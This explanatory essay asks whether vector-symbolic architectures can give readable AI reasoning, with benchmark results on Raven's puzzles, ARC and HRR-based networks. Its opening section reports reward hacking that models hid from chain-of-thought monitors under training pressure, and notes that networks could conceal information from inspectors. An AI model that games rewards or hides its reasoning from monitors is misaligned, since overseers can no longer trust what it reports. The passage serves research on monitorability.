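OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines how well models can reason without writing anything and how well they can control what their written reasoning reveals. Unwritten reasoning improves with some changes in architecture and with lower perplexity, meaning better prediction of text. Control over written reasoning can increase with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and with training on text from other models. OpenAI calls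 both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects more evidence that lower perplexity goes with better unwritten reasoning. If so, the problem is difficult to avoid, because predicting text well is the main goal of a language model's initial training.

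These abilities make omissions possible, and they occurred in a training run at Google. The company penalized the model for shortcuts, such as exploiting a flaw in how a task is graded, and accidentally applied the penalty to its written reasoning too. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent during training, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26 percent, so a monitor that counted those words would have wrongly indicated a great improvement. The share of shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 percent, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

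This run was small and did not contribute to any production model. Still, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, so the penalty was probably the cause. In some other training runs, OpenAI accidentally let the models that graded answers see the reasoning too, but it found no clear loss of monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with that analysis.

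A VSA would face the same pressure. If training penalises a network whenever the inspector finds an unwanted symbol in its record, the network can avoid the penalty by moving the information into dimensions that no score covers. A fixed codebook only ensures that the inspector keeps reading the same dimensions, so it does not prevent this.

Training can also make reasoning easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that rewards a model for mutual information between its reasoning and its output, which is how much knowing the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output. The method improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, for example through compression or training against a monitor. In other models it made the reasoning more relevant to the final answer, which is progress on the condition of use.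 But an answer could depend on an odd turn of phrase in the reasoning rather than on its meaning, and mutual information includes both kinds of dependence. The full paper, which has the same title (2026), acknowledges that no training objective can guarantee that a model won't learn to write reasoning that looks monitorable while concealing some of its reasoning.

Text may not be essential for monitoring. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) compared models that write out their reasoning with models that reason in a few continuous vectors. The monitors had to detect whether a model had relied on a hint in mathematics and question answering. Their success depended less on whether the reasoning was written than on the task and how much access they had to the model's internals. For example, it mattered whether a task's correct answer constrained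 the reasoning that could support it. These results help the case for VSAs in one way, since VSAs are designed to give access to internals. They also suggest that a monitor may get useful information from vectors that nobody designed to be readable.

### Whether transparency costs capability

The most capable language models write out their reasoning, so inspecting that reasoning satisfies the fifth premise. A VSA still has to be shown to satisfy it. Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate. A list of three if-then rules, based only on age and the number of past crimes, predicts rearrest about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset. Being able to interpret the results improved performance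 more, because it helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from.

Rudin's argument applies mainly to structured data with meaningful features, such as a person's age or the history of a cable. A finished VSA record is data of this kind, so the argument gives some reason to expect a system that starts with one to perform well. Images and sentences must first be converted into records. Rudin grants that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, but argues that designers can build some forms of interpretability into vision models without losing accuracy. The parcel robot still depends on a neural network to write its records.

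## Reasoning tests: what these systems have solved

Most of the evidence on whether a VSA system can be capable as well as readable comes from Raven's progressive matrices, a test from the 1930s. Psychologists use it to measure reasoning that depends little on learned facts. Each puzzle is a grid of pictures, usually three by three, with the last picture missing. The test-taker works out the rules that govern the rows and picks the missing picture from a set of candidates. The test suits VSAs because its rules concern attributes such as number and size, which are easy to encode as hypervectors.

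### The first solvers

In 2011 Daniel Rasmussen and Chris Eliasmith built a solver that represents the rule of a puzzle as a vector. As Joffe and Eliasmith describe it, the program finds the difference between each cell and the next by unbinding the first cell's vector from the second's, then averages these differences. It predicts the last cell by binding the average to the vector for the second-last cell. Suppose the rows contain 1, 2 and 3 shapes, then 2, 3 and 4, then 3, 4 and a blank, and the code for n shapes is ONEⁿ, or n copies of the vector ONE bound together. Each of the five differences is a noisy copy of ONE. Averaging them reduces the noise, and binding the average to ONE⁴ gives approximately ONE⁵, the code for 5 shapes.

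An inspector can compare the rule vector with a codebook, as with any other hypervector. But averaging works only if the change from each cell to the next is the same. If the third cell is the sum of the first two, the rows 2, 3, 5 and 1, 4, 5 have differences of 1, 2, 3 and 1, and their average can't be used to predict a missing cell. Hersche, Zeqiri and colleagues (2022) note in *A Neuro-vector-symbolic Architecture for Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices* that this solver handled only progressions, in which a value rises or falls by a fixed step. It also could not turn the pictures into symbols itself.

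Spaun, which Eliasmith's group published in 2012, used similar operations in a simulated brain of about 2.5 million spiking neurons. It took images of digits as input, performed eight tasks, including a simple Raven's puzzle made of digits, and wrote its answers with a simulated arm. Spaun modeled how a brain might use such vectors, and its tasks were easy for ordinary programs.

### From a picture to an answer

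The neuro-vector-symbolic architecture (NVSA) of Hersche and colleagues starts from images and handles more kinds of rule. They tested it on RAVEN, a set of 70,000 computer-generated puzzles with eight candidate answers each. The panels contain up to nine shapes in one of seven layouts. One of four rules governs each attribute. Its value can stay constant along a row, change by 1 or 2 from one panel to the next, or, in the third panel, equal the sum or difference of the values in the first two. Under the fourth rule, "distribute three", every row has the same three values in a different order.

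NVSA first has to describe each panel. It has four codebooks of random vectors with 512 entries, for 5 types of shape, 6 sizes, 10 shades and 22 positions. The vector for an object is the product of one entry from each, and the vector for a panel is the sum of its objects, rounded to +1s and −1s. A standard image-recognition network, ResNet-18, learns to turn the picture into a vector close to this sum. To read it, NVSA compares it with all 6,600 possible objects and adds up the similarities for each attribute value, which gives probabilities such as "90 percent square". (Hersche and colleagues suggest that a resonator network could replace the list of 6,600.)

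The reasoning part uses a second code, in which binding does arithmetic. Its vectors have four blocks of 256 entries, and each block contains a single 1. Binding two vectors adds the positions of their 1s within each block, wrapping around at 256. Suppose the vector e stands for the number one and has its 1s at positions 17, 90, 201 and 45. Then e² has them at 34, 180, 146 and 90, and e³ at 51, 14, 91 and 135. Binding e² to e³ gives 85, 194, 237 and 225, which is e⁵. If the network assigns a probability of 80 percent to a two and 20 percent to a three, the vector is 0.8e² + 0.2e³, and binding preserves both possibilities.

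Now suppose the panels contain 1, 2 and 3 shapes in the first row, 2, 3 and 5 in the second, and 1, 4 and a blank in the third. Let a(i, j) be the vector for the number of shapes in row i and column j. NVSA scores the addition rule as

sim(a(1,1) ⊗ a(1,2), a(1,3)) × sim(a(2,1) ⊗ a(2,2), a(2,3)),

multiplied by a further hand-written check. Both similarities are 1 here. The first row would also fit a progression, but the second row rules that out. NVSA then applies the winning rule to the last row, and e ⊗ e⁴ = e⁵ predicts five shapes. For distribute three, it uses the fact that a product does not depend on the order of its factors. If the two complete rows have the same product, and so do the two complete columns, the rule probably holds. Unbinding the two known panels of the last row from that product leaves the missing one.

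The system repeats this for position, type, size and shade. It then chooses the candidate whose attribute probabilities are closest to the predicted ones.

### How well NVSA did, and what people supplied

NVSA averaged 87.7 percent on RAVEN. *Towards Efficient Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) puts human performance at 84.4 percent. But each wrong answer in RAVEN differs from the right one in a single attribute, so a program can find the right answer without using the puzzle itself, by picking the most common value of each attribute among the candidates. I-RAVEN, a later version, removes this shortcut, and most deep-learning systems fall below 50 percent on it. NVSA scored 88.1 percent on I-RAVEN because it predicts the missing panel before it evaluates the candidates. The best purely neural system scored about four points lower.

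NVSA did much worse on some I-RAVEN puzzles than its average suggests. It scored 99.8 percent on puzzles with one shape in the centre but only 54.3 percent on those with a three-by-three grid of shapes. When Hersche and colleagues gave the reasoning part the true attributes for the grid puzzles, it reached 96.89 percent. The rules were therefore sound, and most errors came from the network's encoding or from reading the attributes off its vector.

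The network also failed to recognise combinations of attributes that were missing from its training images, such as a small dark hexagon. A modified encoding, which added vectors as well as multiplying them, reached at most 72 percent on such objects. The algebra can represent any combination of known attributes, which is the systematicity that Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for, but the network that produces the vectors lacks this systematicity. One likely reason is that the products for a small dark hexagon and a small dark square are nearly orthogonal, so training on one does little to help the network recognise the other.

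NVSA is faster than an earlier system, PrAE, because it tests many possibilities in superposition, while PrAE searches through them one by one. In the three-by-three grid, a panel can have 511 patterns of occupied places, which gives the "distribute three" rule more than 260 million variants. PrAE needed 10.7 days to solve 2,000 grid puzzles with a full search, while NVSA took 63 minutes, 244 times faster. PrAE normally skips part of the search and takes 10.8 hours, with slightly lower accuracy, so the practical gain is about tenfold. Systems of this kind are still slow compared with ordinary neural networks. Wan and colleagues profiled seven of them, including NVSA, and found that on standard processors the symbolic steps spend much of their time waiting for data from memory.

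Hersche and colleagues supplied nearly all of the reasoning themselves. They wrote the formula for every rule, chose the attributes and their possible values, gave the system each puzzle's layout, and trained a separate copy for each layout. Only the image network learned, from puzzles labelled with the correct answer and the correct rule for each attribute.

In return, a person can read the attribute probabilities for every panel, the probability of each rule and the predicted answer. The reasoning part receives nothing else from the network, so someone who reads all the probabilities, not just the likeliest values, has a complete account of what the system uses. The labels are less reliable, because nobody tells the network during this training which shapes a panel contains. Swapping "triangle" and "square" would leave constant and distribute-three rules intact, as with "red" and "blue"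 in the parcel robot's codebook. Arithmetic rules don't apply to shapes, so only the progressions push the network towards the right names.

### Systems that learn the rules

Hersche, di Stefano and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Abduction for Visual Abstract Reasoning via Learning Rules in Vector-symbolic Architectures*, replaced the hand-written rules with a template:

(c₁ ⊗ c₂ ⊗ c₃) ⊘ (c₄ ⊗ c₅ ⊗ c₆).

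Since binding adds and unbinding subtracts, this expression is a sum of three values minus a sum of three others. Each value c is a weighted average of the panels and a neutral vector that stands for zero. The program, Learn-VRF, learns the weights from examples. It receives the true attributes instead of images, so the test measures only reasoning.

The learned rules can be written out as formulas. One of them is (a(3,2) ⊗ a(3,1) ⊗ a(3,1)) ⊘ a(3,1), which simplifies to a(3,2) ⊗ a(3,1), the addition rule. Another simplifies to a(3,1) ⊗ a(1,1) ⊘ a(1,2), which covers both the constant rule and one of the two distribute-three orders. If the values within each row are equal, it returns a(3,1), and if the first row is x, y, z and the third begins y, z, it returns x. A person needs some algebra to see this, and the formula is slightly incomplete because it includes only the panel with the largest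 weight for each term.

Learned rules also transferred well to new attributes. When Hersche and colleagues withheld one pairing of rule and attribute from training, such as a constant shape, Learn-VRF scored at least 98.8 percent on it. An ordinary neural network with 60 times as many trainable parameters scored between 15 and 75 percent on withheld pairings, although it nearly matched Learn-VRF on familiar pairings in the same layout.

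Learn-VRF learns separate formulas for the three rows, and they need not agree. It chooses a rule by testing the first two formulas, then answers with the third, so a person who reads only the third can misjudge why the program chose the rule. Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Learning Abductive Reasoning using VSA Distributed Representations*, fixed this in a successor called ARLC by using the same formula for every row. Sharing the formulas cut the trainable parameters by two thirds, and other changes, mainly removing a set of learned key vectors, reduced them to 480.

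ARLC has twelve terms per rule instead of six because a simpler formula can fit puzzles where its rule doesn't hold. For example, in a puzzle with the rows 9, 0, 9 and 6, 3, 9, followed by 3, 2 and a blank, both complete rows fit addition. They also fit a formula for distribute three that adds up another row and subtracts the two known values, since 18 − 9 − 0 and 18 − 6 − 3 are both 9. Addition predicts 5 for the blank and the other formula predicts 13, so the choice between them is random. The extra terms let a rule include a check that cancels out only when distribute three holds. A reader of such a rule has to separate the part that computes the answer from the part that checks whether the rule applies.

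The table compares accuracy on I-RAVEN in percent. MLP is the ordinary neural network just described.

| System | Input | One central shape | 2×2 grid | 3×3 grid | Average of seven layouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVSA | images | 99.8 | 96.2 | 54.3 | 88.1 |
| Learn-VRF | true attributes | 99.1 | 73.5 | 50.9 | 84.1 |
| ARLC | true attributes | 98.4 | 83.4 | 80.0 | 92.4 |
| MLP | true attributes | 97.6 | 87.1 | 61.8 | 87.1 |
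| GPT-3 | true attributes as text | 86.4 | 83.2 | 81.8 | 86.5 |

ARLC has the highest average, which Camposampiero and colleagues present as an improvement on NVSA. The comparison is unfair to NVSA, which had to read the attributes from images. When given the true attributes, NVSA's hand-written rules scored 96.89 percent on the 3×3 grid, compared with 80.0 for ARLC. Learning the rules therefore reduced the designer's work but lost some accuracy. ARLC cannot learn three of the rules for position. One of them fills every place that is occupied in either of the first two panels. This is a logical "or" applied place by place, which no sum or difference of whole-panel codes can express.

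### Language models on Raven's puzzles

GPT-3, a 2020 language model not trained for this test, did about as well on average as the systems built for it. *Towards Learning to Reason* (Hersche, Camposampiero et al., 2024) made a closer comparison with GPT-4 (June 2023 version) and Llama-3 70B (2024). It used only puzzles with one central shape, because earlier results showed that a language model could keep its accuracy on the grid layouts while using only the last row.

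They also built a harder test, I-RAVEN-X, with ten panels in each row and attribute values up to 999. The table gives accuracy in percent. "Programmed" means that people wrote ARLC's rules by hand.

| System | I-RAVEN | I-RAVEN-X, values below 50 | Below 100 | Below 1,000 | Arithmetic rule only, below 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 93.2 | 82.2 | 79.6 | 76.6 | 8.4 |
| Llama-3 70B | 85.0 | 76.8 | 73.0 | 74.2 | 0.4 |
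| ARLC, learned | 98.4 | 95.0 | 95.0 | 90.6 | 61.6 |
| ARLC, programmed | 97.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 99.5 |

The language models handled most rules but not long sums. ARLC has addition built into its binding operation, and a designer can extend its range without retraining by adding entries to the codebook. The learned version still got more than a third of the arithmetic wrong at the widest range. A designer also had to enlarge the template from 12 terms to 22 for the longer rows.

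These results are weak evidence about transformers in general. The models were instructed to return only the missing numbers, so they had to add up as many as nine values without writing anything down. GPT-4's score also depended on how it was queried. It scored 56 percent when it had to choose among the candidates with all the attributes in one prompt, and 93.2 percent when it predicted each attribute separately and took a majority vote over seven attempts. Hersche and colleagues left out o1-preview, an early model that reasons in writing, because access was limited and another study had reported only 18 percent for it on RAVEN. The comparison therefore covers models from 2023 and 2024 that answered without writing out their reasoning.

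The wide range also makes ARLC's vectors harder to interpret. If they still have blocks of 256 entries, the code repeats every 256 values, so 5 and 261 have the same vector. This rarely affects the choice among eight answers, but someone who decoded the predicted vector could not tell which number it stood for.

### A solver for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus

Raven's puzzles use a handful of rules that a designer can list in advance. Listing the rules is much harder for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC-AGI), which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019, because no two tasks have the same solution. Each task shows typically three pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out how the first grid of each pair becomes the second. It must then produce the output for a new grid with every cell correct, without any candidate answers to choose from.

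In November 2025 Joffe and Eliasmith published what they believe is the first VSA solver for ARC. It describes each object in a grid with three vectors, one each for colour, centre and shape. The centre vector encodes a point in space using fractional powers, and the shape vector is the sum of the positions of the object's cells relative to that centre. The solver then works in three stages.

The solver first looks for a set of actions that explains the examples. It can divide a grid into objects in six ways, such as by grouping touching cells of the same colour, and it starts with the one that gives the clearest matches between input and output. It pairs each output object with the most similar input object. If the two differ most in colour, it considers only actions that change colour. Several actions may explain the same object, so the solver looks for the smallest set that explains all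 the output objects. In one task, "move by (5.5, −1.5)" explains one of the eight output objects and "place the centre at (1, 1)" explains two, so the solver prefers the second.

Next, for each action, the solver trains a very small neural network on the input objects to learn when the action applies. It chooses which attributes to give the network by leaving out each example in turn and testing how well the learned condition predicts it. Finally, it applies the resulting program to the new grid.

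Joffe and Eliasmith give an example in which the grid contains vertical stripes, and the shortest should become red and the tallest blue. The solver finds that recolouring depends only on shape. One network compares each stripe with a single learned vector, or prototype, and turns the similarity into a probability that the stripe changes colour. This probability is high for tall stripes, whose similarity is positive, and for short ones, whose similarity is near zero. It is low for stripes of medium height, whose similarity is negative. A second network maps the shape to a colour. Since the prototype is a valid hypervector, one can draw it as a picture that shows which cells count for or against recolouring.

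The picture also shows a limitation. The solver considers each stripe separately, so it has learned to recognize stripes of roughly a certain height rather than the shortest stripe in the grid. The program would fail on a grid whose shortest stripe was as tall as the medium ones in the examples. Someone could predict this failure by inspecting the program, without running it, which is the kind of benefit advocates of readable systems hope for.

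### The solver's scores

The solver correctly answered 10.8 percent of the 400 public training tasks in ARC-AGI-1 and 3.0 percent of the 400 harder evaluation tasks. It does not learn from the training tasks, so both sets serve as tests. It scored zero on the evaluation tasks of the newer ARC-AGI-2.

The system found a program that reproduced every example in 48.8 percent of the training tasks and 33.5 percent of the evaluation tasks. Only about one in five of these programs for the training tasks, and one in eleven for the evaluation tasks, also gave the correct output for the new grid. A readable rule can fit all the examples and still be wrong, and a person would need to understand the task to notice.

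The solver did much better on simpler tests. It scored 94.5 percent on Sort-of-ARC, where it has to move all the objects of a certain colour or shape by one cell. It scored 100 percent when the condition was a colour and 89 percent when it was a shape, because similar shapes have similar vectors and the solver sometimes moved a U as well as an O. On 1D-ARC, where each grid is a single row, it scored 83.1 percent, while GPT-4, answering directly, averaged about 42 percent.

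The solver's accuracy on each type of task depends heavily on the operations that people supplied. It has eleven, including recolouring, moving and filling in. It solved every "Fill" task in 1D-ARC, while GPT-4 solved 66 percent, but it solved only 46 percent of a variant called "Padded Fill". It has no operation for reflection, and it solved 12 percent of the tasks that required flipping a pattern, while GPT-4 solved 70 percent. Joffe and Eliasmith acknowledge that a general system would have to invent new operations as it went along.

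A second solver represents whole programs as vectors, whereas the first represents objects. *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (Joffe and Eliasmith, 2026) reports that this solver scored 13.5 percent on the ARC-AGI-1 training tasks and 3.5 percent on the evaluation tasks. The vectors guide the search, which makes it 235 times more efficient than trying every program. *Abstract Reasoning with Vector Symbolic Algebras* (Joffe, 2026) reports that the two solvers combined scored 21.0 percent on the training tasks and 6.3 percent on the evaluation tasks. These totals are close to the sums of the separate scores, so the solvers mostly succeed on different tasks. This suggests each is limited largely by what its own operations can express.

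### Transformers on the same tasks

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8 percent on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmark. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 98.5 and 93.8 percent. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 scored 97 and 98 percent. Joffe and Eliasmith's 2025 statement that ARC remained extremely difficult for even the most advanced AI systems is therefore out of date, and Joffe's thesis a year later makes an exception for the most advanced ones.

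ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with unfamiliar game-like environments, in which the player has to discover the rules by acting. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43 and 0.18 percent for the best models of spring 2026. By November, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 Astra at 100 percent.

The VSA solvers were scored on public tasks, while the transformers were scored on tasks that ARC Prize keeps hidden so that nobody can train on them. This makes the gap more striking, since the transformers could not have memorized the hidden tasks.

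### Compute, data and built-in knowledge

A defender of VSAs can object, with some justification, that the transformers had far more computing power and training data. Joffe and Eliasmith's solvers need no training beyond the few examples in each task, while a large language model learns from a substantial share of all published text and costs far more to run. In December 2025 ARC Prize listed Anthropic's Opus 4.5 at $2.20 per ARC-AGI-2 task, with a score of 37.6 percent. GPT-6 Astra's first run on ARC-AGI-3 cost $26,000.

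But small neural networks have also done better than the VSA solvers. ARC Prize reports that CompressARC, from one of its prize-winning papers of 2025, trains on a single puzzle with no other data and scores roughly 20 to 34 percent on ARC-AGI-1. The Tiny Recursive Model has about 7 million parameters, fewer than the image network in NVSA, and scores about 45 percent. A lack of data and computing power therefore can't fully explain the VSA solvers' low scores.

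On Raven's puzzles, the VSA systems had more built-in knowledge than the language models. Both received the attributes, but the VSA systems also had an operation that adds numbers exactly, and either the rules or a template that could express most of them. The language models had to recognise the rules and do the sums themselves. A system that already contains the right concepts should do well with 480 parameters, and the ARC results show that performance is worse when the concepts are missing. For an engineer with a narrow and well-understood task, supplying the concepts may be worthwhile to get a system that people can read. This is much harder to do for a general reasoner, because nobody can list the concepts in advance.

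Readable solutions do not require a VSA, either. SOAR, another prize-winning system, fine-tunes a language model to write and improve programs for ARC tasks. It solved up to 52 percent of ARC-AGI-1 without a hand-made set of operations. A person can read and run its final program, but cannot read the network that wrote it.

The largest models show some of their work in text. ARC Prize's staff compared models' written reasoning with their moves in 160 attempts at ARC-AGI-3. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, reports that the model described unfamiliar games as compact sets of logical rules and invented shorthand to track them. Notes like these resemble the symbolic records that a VSA designer would build by hand, but nobody has defined what the shorthand means, and the model may not act on everything it writes.

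The same report compares two ways of running the model. In the standard set-up, GPT-6 Astra could carry forward only the notes it selected, and it scored 62.7 percent. OpenAI's adapter also preserved reasoning that the evaluators could not read, and the score rose to 99.9 percent at a lower cost. The higher-scoring set-up was therefore less open to inspection, but the hidden reasoning may not account for the whole difference, because the adapter also condensed long conversations.

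## What happens to readability when the vectors are learned

Even VSA solvers that learn their rules, such as ARLC, use codebooks that a designer filled in advance. People can read those vectors because the designer chose what each one represents. In other systems, training also changes the vectors, or the networks that produce them, in whatever way improves performance, whether or not people can read the result.

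### Classes as sums of examples

The simplest learned hypervector is the prototype in a hyperdimensional classifier. *Cross-Layer Design of Vector-Symbolic Computing* (Du, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that first encodes each training example as a hypervector, typically by multiplying its features by a fixed random matrix. The classifier then adds up the hypervectors in each class to get that class's prototype. It classifies a new input by encoding it the same way and choosing the most similar prototype.

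One pass through the data is enough, but further passes can correct errors. If the program mistakes an example h of class A for class B, it changes the two prototypes:

C_A ← C_A + η(1 − δ)h and C_B ← C_B − η(1 − δ)h.

Here η sets the step size, and δ is the similarity between the example and the prototype, so an example that is already close to the prototype causes only a small change.

The encoding determines what a person can learn from a prototype. Suppose each example is a record such as colour ⊗ red + size ⊗ small, and a class has 70 red and 30 green examples. Unbinding "colour" from the prototype gives 70 times "red" plus 30 times "green" plus crosstalk, so a reader can estimate how common each colour is. But the prototype does not show which colours went with which sizes. A class of 50 small red and 50 large green apples has exactly the same prototype as a class of 50 large red and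 50 small green ones. This is the superposition catastrophe again, because the encoding binds "red" to "colour" but not to "small".

The same loss limits accuracy. Those two classes have identical prototypes, so a classifier can only guess between them. Correcting the prototypes cannot fully solve this, because each score is the sum of one part for colour and one for size. For any pair of prototypes, the first class's lead over the second on small red apples plus its lead on large green ones equals the sum of its leads on large red and small green ones. Classifying all four kinds correctly would require the first sum to be positive and the second negative, so the classifier must get at least one kind wrong. An ordinary neural network with a small hidden layer can learn all four. A designer could fix this by adding products such as red ⊗ small to the encoding, but would have to know that this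 combination matters.

Many encoders avoid this limit by making the similarity of two hypervectors approximate a kernel, a nonlinear measure of how alike the original inputs are. An input's score for a class is then the sum of its kernel similarities to all the training examples in that class. A person can explain a decision by citing the examples that contributed most, but the hypervectors have no named roles to unbind.

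Corrections also change what a prototype means. When the program misclassifies an example, it adds the example again to the correct class's prototype and subtracts it from the prototype of the class it wrongly chose. If it often mistook green apples for something else, the corrected apple prototype would overstate how common green apples are.

### Binding vectors from trained models

Networks that learn from text don't produce random vectors. In *Sutra*, Leonhart (2026) tested binding on embeddings, the vectors that trained models assign to their inputs. Three of the models were trained on text and one, ESM-2, on proteins. Each test stored several role-filler pairs in one vector and recovered the fillers from a codebook of 84 entries. The table gives accuracy in percent.

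| Model | Dimensions | MAP, 8 pairs | Rotation, 8 pairs | MAP, 48 pairs | Rotation, 48 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nomic-embed-text | 768 | 87.5 | 100 | 48.3 | 93.3 |
| all-minilm | 384 | 7.5 | 100 | 1.7 | 42.3 |
| mxbai-embed-large | 1,024 | 2.5 | 100 | 1.0 | 72.1 |
| ESM-2 | 320 | 28.7 | 100 | 4.2 | 44.2 |

Guessing would be right 1.2 percent of the time. Random vectors of these lengths would give almost no errors with eight pairs, according to the capacity formula, so the failures of MAP come from the embeddings. The embeddings lie in a narrow cone, so even unrelated words are similar. When all the roles are similar, unbinding one of them retrieves every filler at once. The entries are also not +1 or −1, so multiplying by a role twice distorts the filler instead of restoring it.

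Rotation binding gives each role its own random rotation matrix and applies it to the filler. Reversing the rotation recovers a single filler exactly, and the roles no longer resemble one another. However, each role's matrix contains about a million numbers at 1,024 dimensions. The program generates each matrix from a hash of the role's name, so a near-synonym of the role no longer works as a query. Nested records remained difficult. With four pairs at each level, accuracy was 100 percent for two successive readings but fell to chance by eight.

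Leonhart also trained a classifier written as fuzzy if-then rules, and its accuracy on five classes rose from 18.7 to 100 percent. Training changed only the embeddings that the rules compare with the input, so the text of the rules stayed the same. An inspector can still read them, but the vector behind a name in a rule may no longer represent what that name describes.

### Fixed labels on a trained network

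Networks could not learn through holographic reduced representations (HRR), because exact unbinding is so sensitive to weak frequencies. In *Learning with Holographic Reduced Representations*, Ganesan, Gao and colleagues (2021) solved this with a projection that sets every frequency's strength to 1, as in Fourier HRR, so that the easily computed approximate inverse becomes exact. Without the projection, their networks did no better than random guessing.

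Ganesan and colleagues report that with the projection, a query to a 256-dimensional vector gives about 1 for a stored pair and 0 for an absent one, even with 1,024 pairs stored. Random vectors can give these values only on average. Crosstalk at that load has a standard deviation of √(1,024/256) = 2, twice the difference between the two values, so a reader could learn very little from one query.

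Their main test was many-label classification, in which a network tags a document or product with a few labels out of as many as 670,000. An ordinary network has one output unit per label. The HRR version outputs a vector of only 400 or 3,000 numbers and gives each label a fixed random vector. Two further vectors, p and m, stand for "present" and "missing", so the ideal output is

s = p ⊗ (sum of the present labels) + m ⊗ (sum of the missing labels).

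Training the network to reproduce s failed completely, and the noise formula suggests why. With 30,938 labels and vectors of 3,000 numbers, a present label has a signal of 1, but the missing labels add noise with a standard deviation of about 3.2. Ganesan and colleagues instead trained the network on the queries a reader would make. They unbound p from the output and rewarded similarity to each correct label, then unbound m and penalised similarity to the same labels.

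The table shows how often the top-ranked label was correct, in percent, for networks that differed only in the output layer.

| Dataset | Ordinary output | HRR output |
|---|---|---|
| Bibtex | 46.4 | 60.3 |
| Delicious | 65.0 | 66.5 |
| Mediamill | 84.8 | 83.9 |
| EURLex-4K | 73.4 | 77.2 |
| Wiki10-31K | 80.4 | 81.1 |
| Amazon-13K | 93.0 | 93.3 |
| Delicious-200K | 21.8 | 44.9 |
| Amazon-670K | 34.6 | 19.9 |

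The HRR version was usually somewhat worse at finding rare labels, and it did badly on the dataset with the most labels. But on that dataset it had 42 percent fewer weights in the whole network and trained about six times faster.

These scores do test whether the output can be read, because the program gets its answer by unbinding the output and comparing it with named vectors. But each unit in an ordinary output layer already has a name. The HRR layer makes the output more compact but no more readable, and the hidden layers that produce the answer are as opaque as before.

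### Attention with bound pairs

In a transformer, attention compares every token with every other, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the work. The Hrrformer, which Alam, Raff and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Recasting Self-Attention with Holographic Reduced Representations*, avoids this by superposing the tokens. As in ordinary attention, trained layers compute three vectors for each token: a query, a key to match against queries, and a value that holds the information to pass on. The Hrrformer then binds each key to its value and adds up the pairs for all T tokens:

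β = k₁ ⊗ v₁ + k₂ ⊗ v₂ + … + k_T ⊗ v_T.

For each token, the model unbinds the query from β and measures how similar the result is to that token's value. A softmax turns these similarities into positive weights that sum to 1, and the model multiplies each value by its weight. The amount of computation now grows only in proportion to the sequence length.

The Long Range Arena tests models on long sequences, with tasks such as classifying a film review letter by letter. On five of its tasks, the Hrrformer averaged 60.8 percent with several layers and 60.0 percent with one. An ordinary transformer averaged 54.4 percent, and the best model in the comparison, Luna-256, averaged 62.0 percent. All of them failed a sixth task with 16,000 symbols. The Hrrformer needed 20 passes through the training data, compared with 200 for the others, and its one-layer version processed examples 28 times as fast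 as Luna-256. It also detected malware with 91.0 percent accuracy from the first 16,384 bytes of a file, while an ordinary transformer ran out of memory at half that length.

The Hrrformer has no codebook. Its keys and values come from trained layers, so they don't meet the conditions under which HRR is known to work, as Alam and colleagues acknowledge. The team found that using the unbound vectors directly led to random guessing, and they rely on the softmax as a clean-up step. The softmax removes noise that raises every similarity by the same amount, because the weights depend only on the differences between similarities. Unlike ordinary clean-up, which returns a named symbol, this step only sets how much weight each position gets.

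Individual pairs could not be read from β even if the vectors were random. In the malware model, each of the eight attention heads superposes up to 16,384 pairs in 32 numbers. With that many pairs, the right value would score only √(32/16,384), or about 0.04, standard deviations above the wrong ones. The weights may still reflect broad patterns, and for some photographs they trace the shape of the animal or aeroplane. Images of the weights are a kind of saliency map and have the same limits.

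### Division instead of multiplication

In *A Walsh Hadamard Derived Linear Vector Symbolic Architecture*, Alam, Oberle and colleagues (2024) designed a form of binding for trained networks. Hadamard-derived linear binding (HLB) multiplies vectors entry by entry, as MAP does, but unbinds by dividing. This recovers a single filler exactly even if the entries are not +1 or −1. To avoid dividing by numbers close to zero, HLB draws each entry from a narrow range around +μ or −μ, where μ is a constant. If training later shrank one of a role's entries to a hundredth of its usual size, division would make the noise in that position a hundred times larger.

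With random vectors, HLB retrieved fillers about as well as HRR and better than MAP. It also beat both on all eight many-label datasets. On Mediamill, for instance, HLB scored 88.1 for ranking the correct labels near the top, compared with 83.9 for HRR.

Another test used binding to hide information. A user binds an image to a random secret vector, sends the result to an untrusted server that runs most of the network, and unbinds the server's output locally. HLB reached 58.8 percent accuracy on images from 100 classes, compared with 48.8 percent for HRR. Except with handwritten digits, clustering algorithms recovered almost no information about the classes from the server's data. Binding can therefore make a vector readable only to someone who has the right vectors. None of these tests examined whether symbols could be read from a trained network's hidden layers.

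### Making learned vectors behave like random ones

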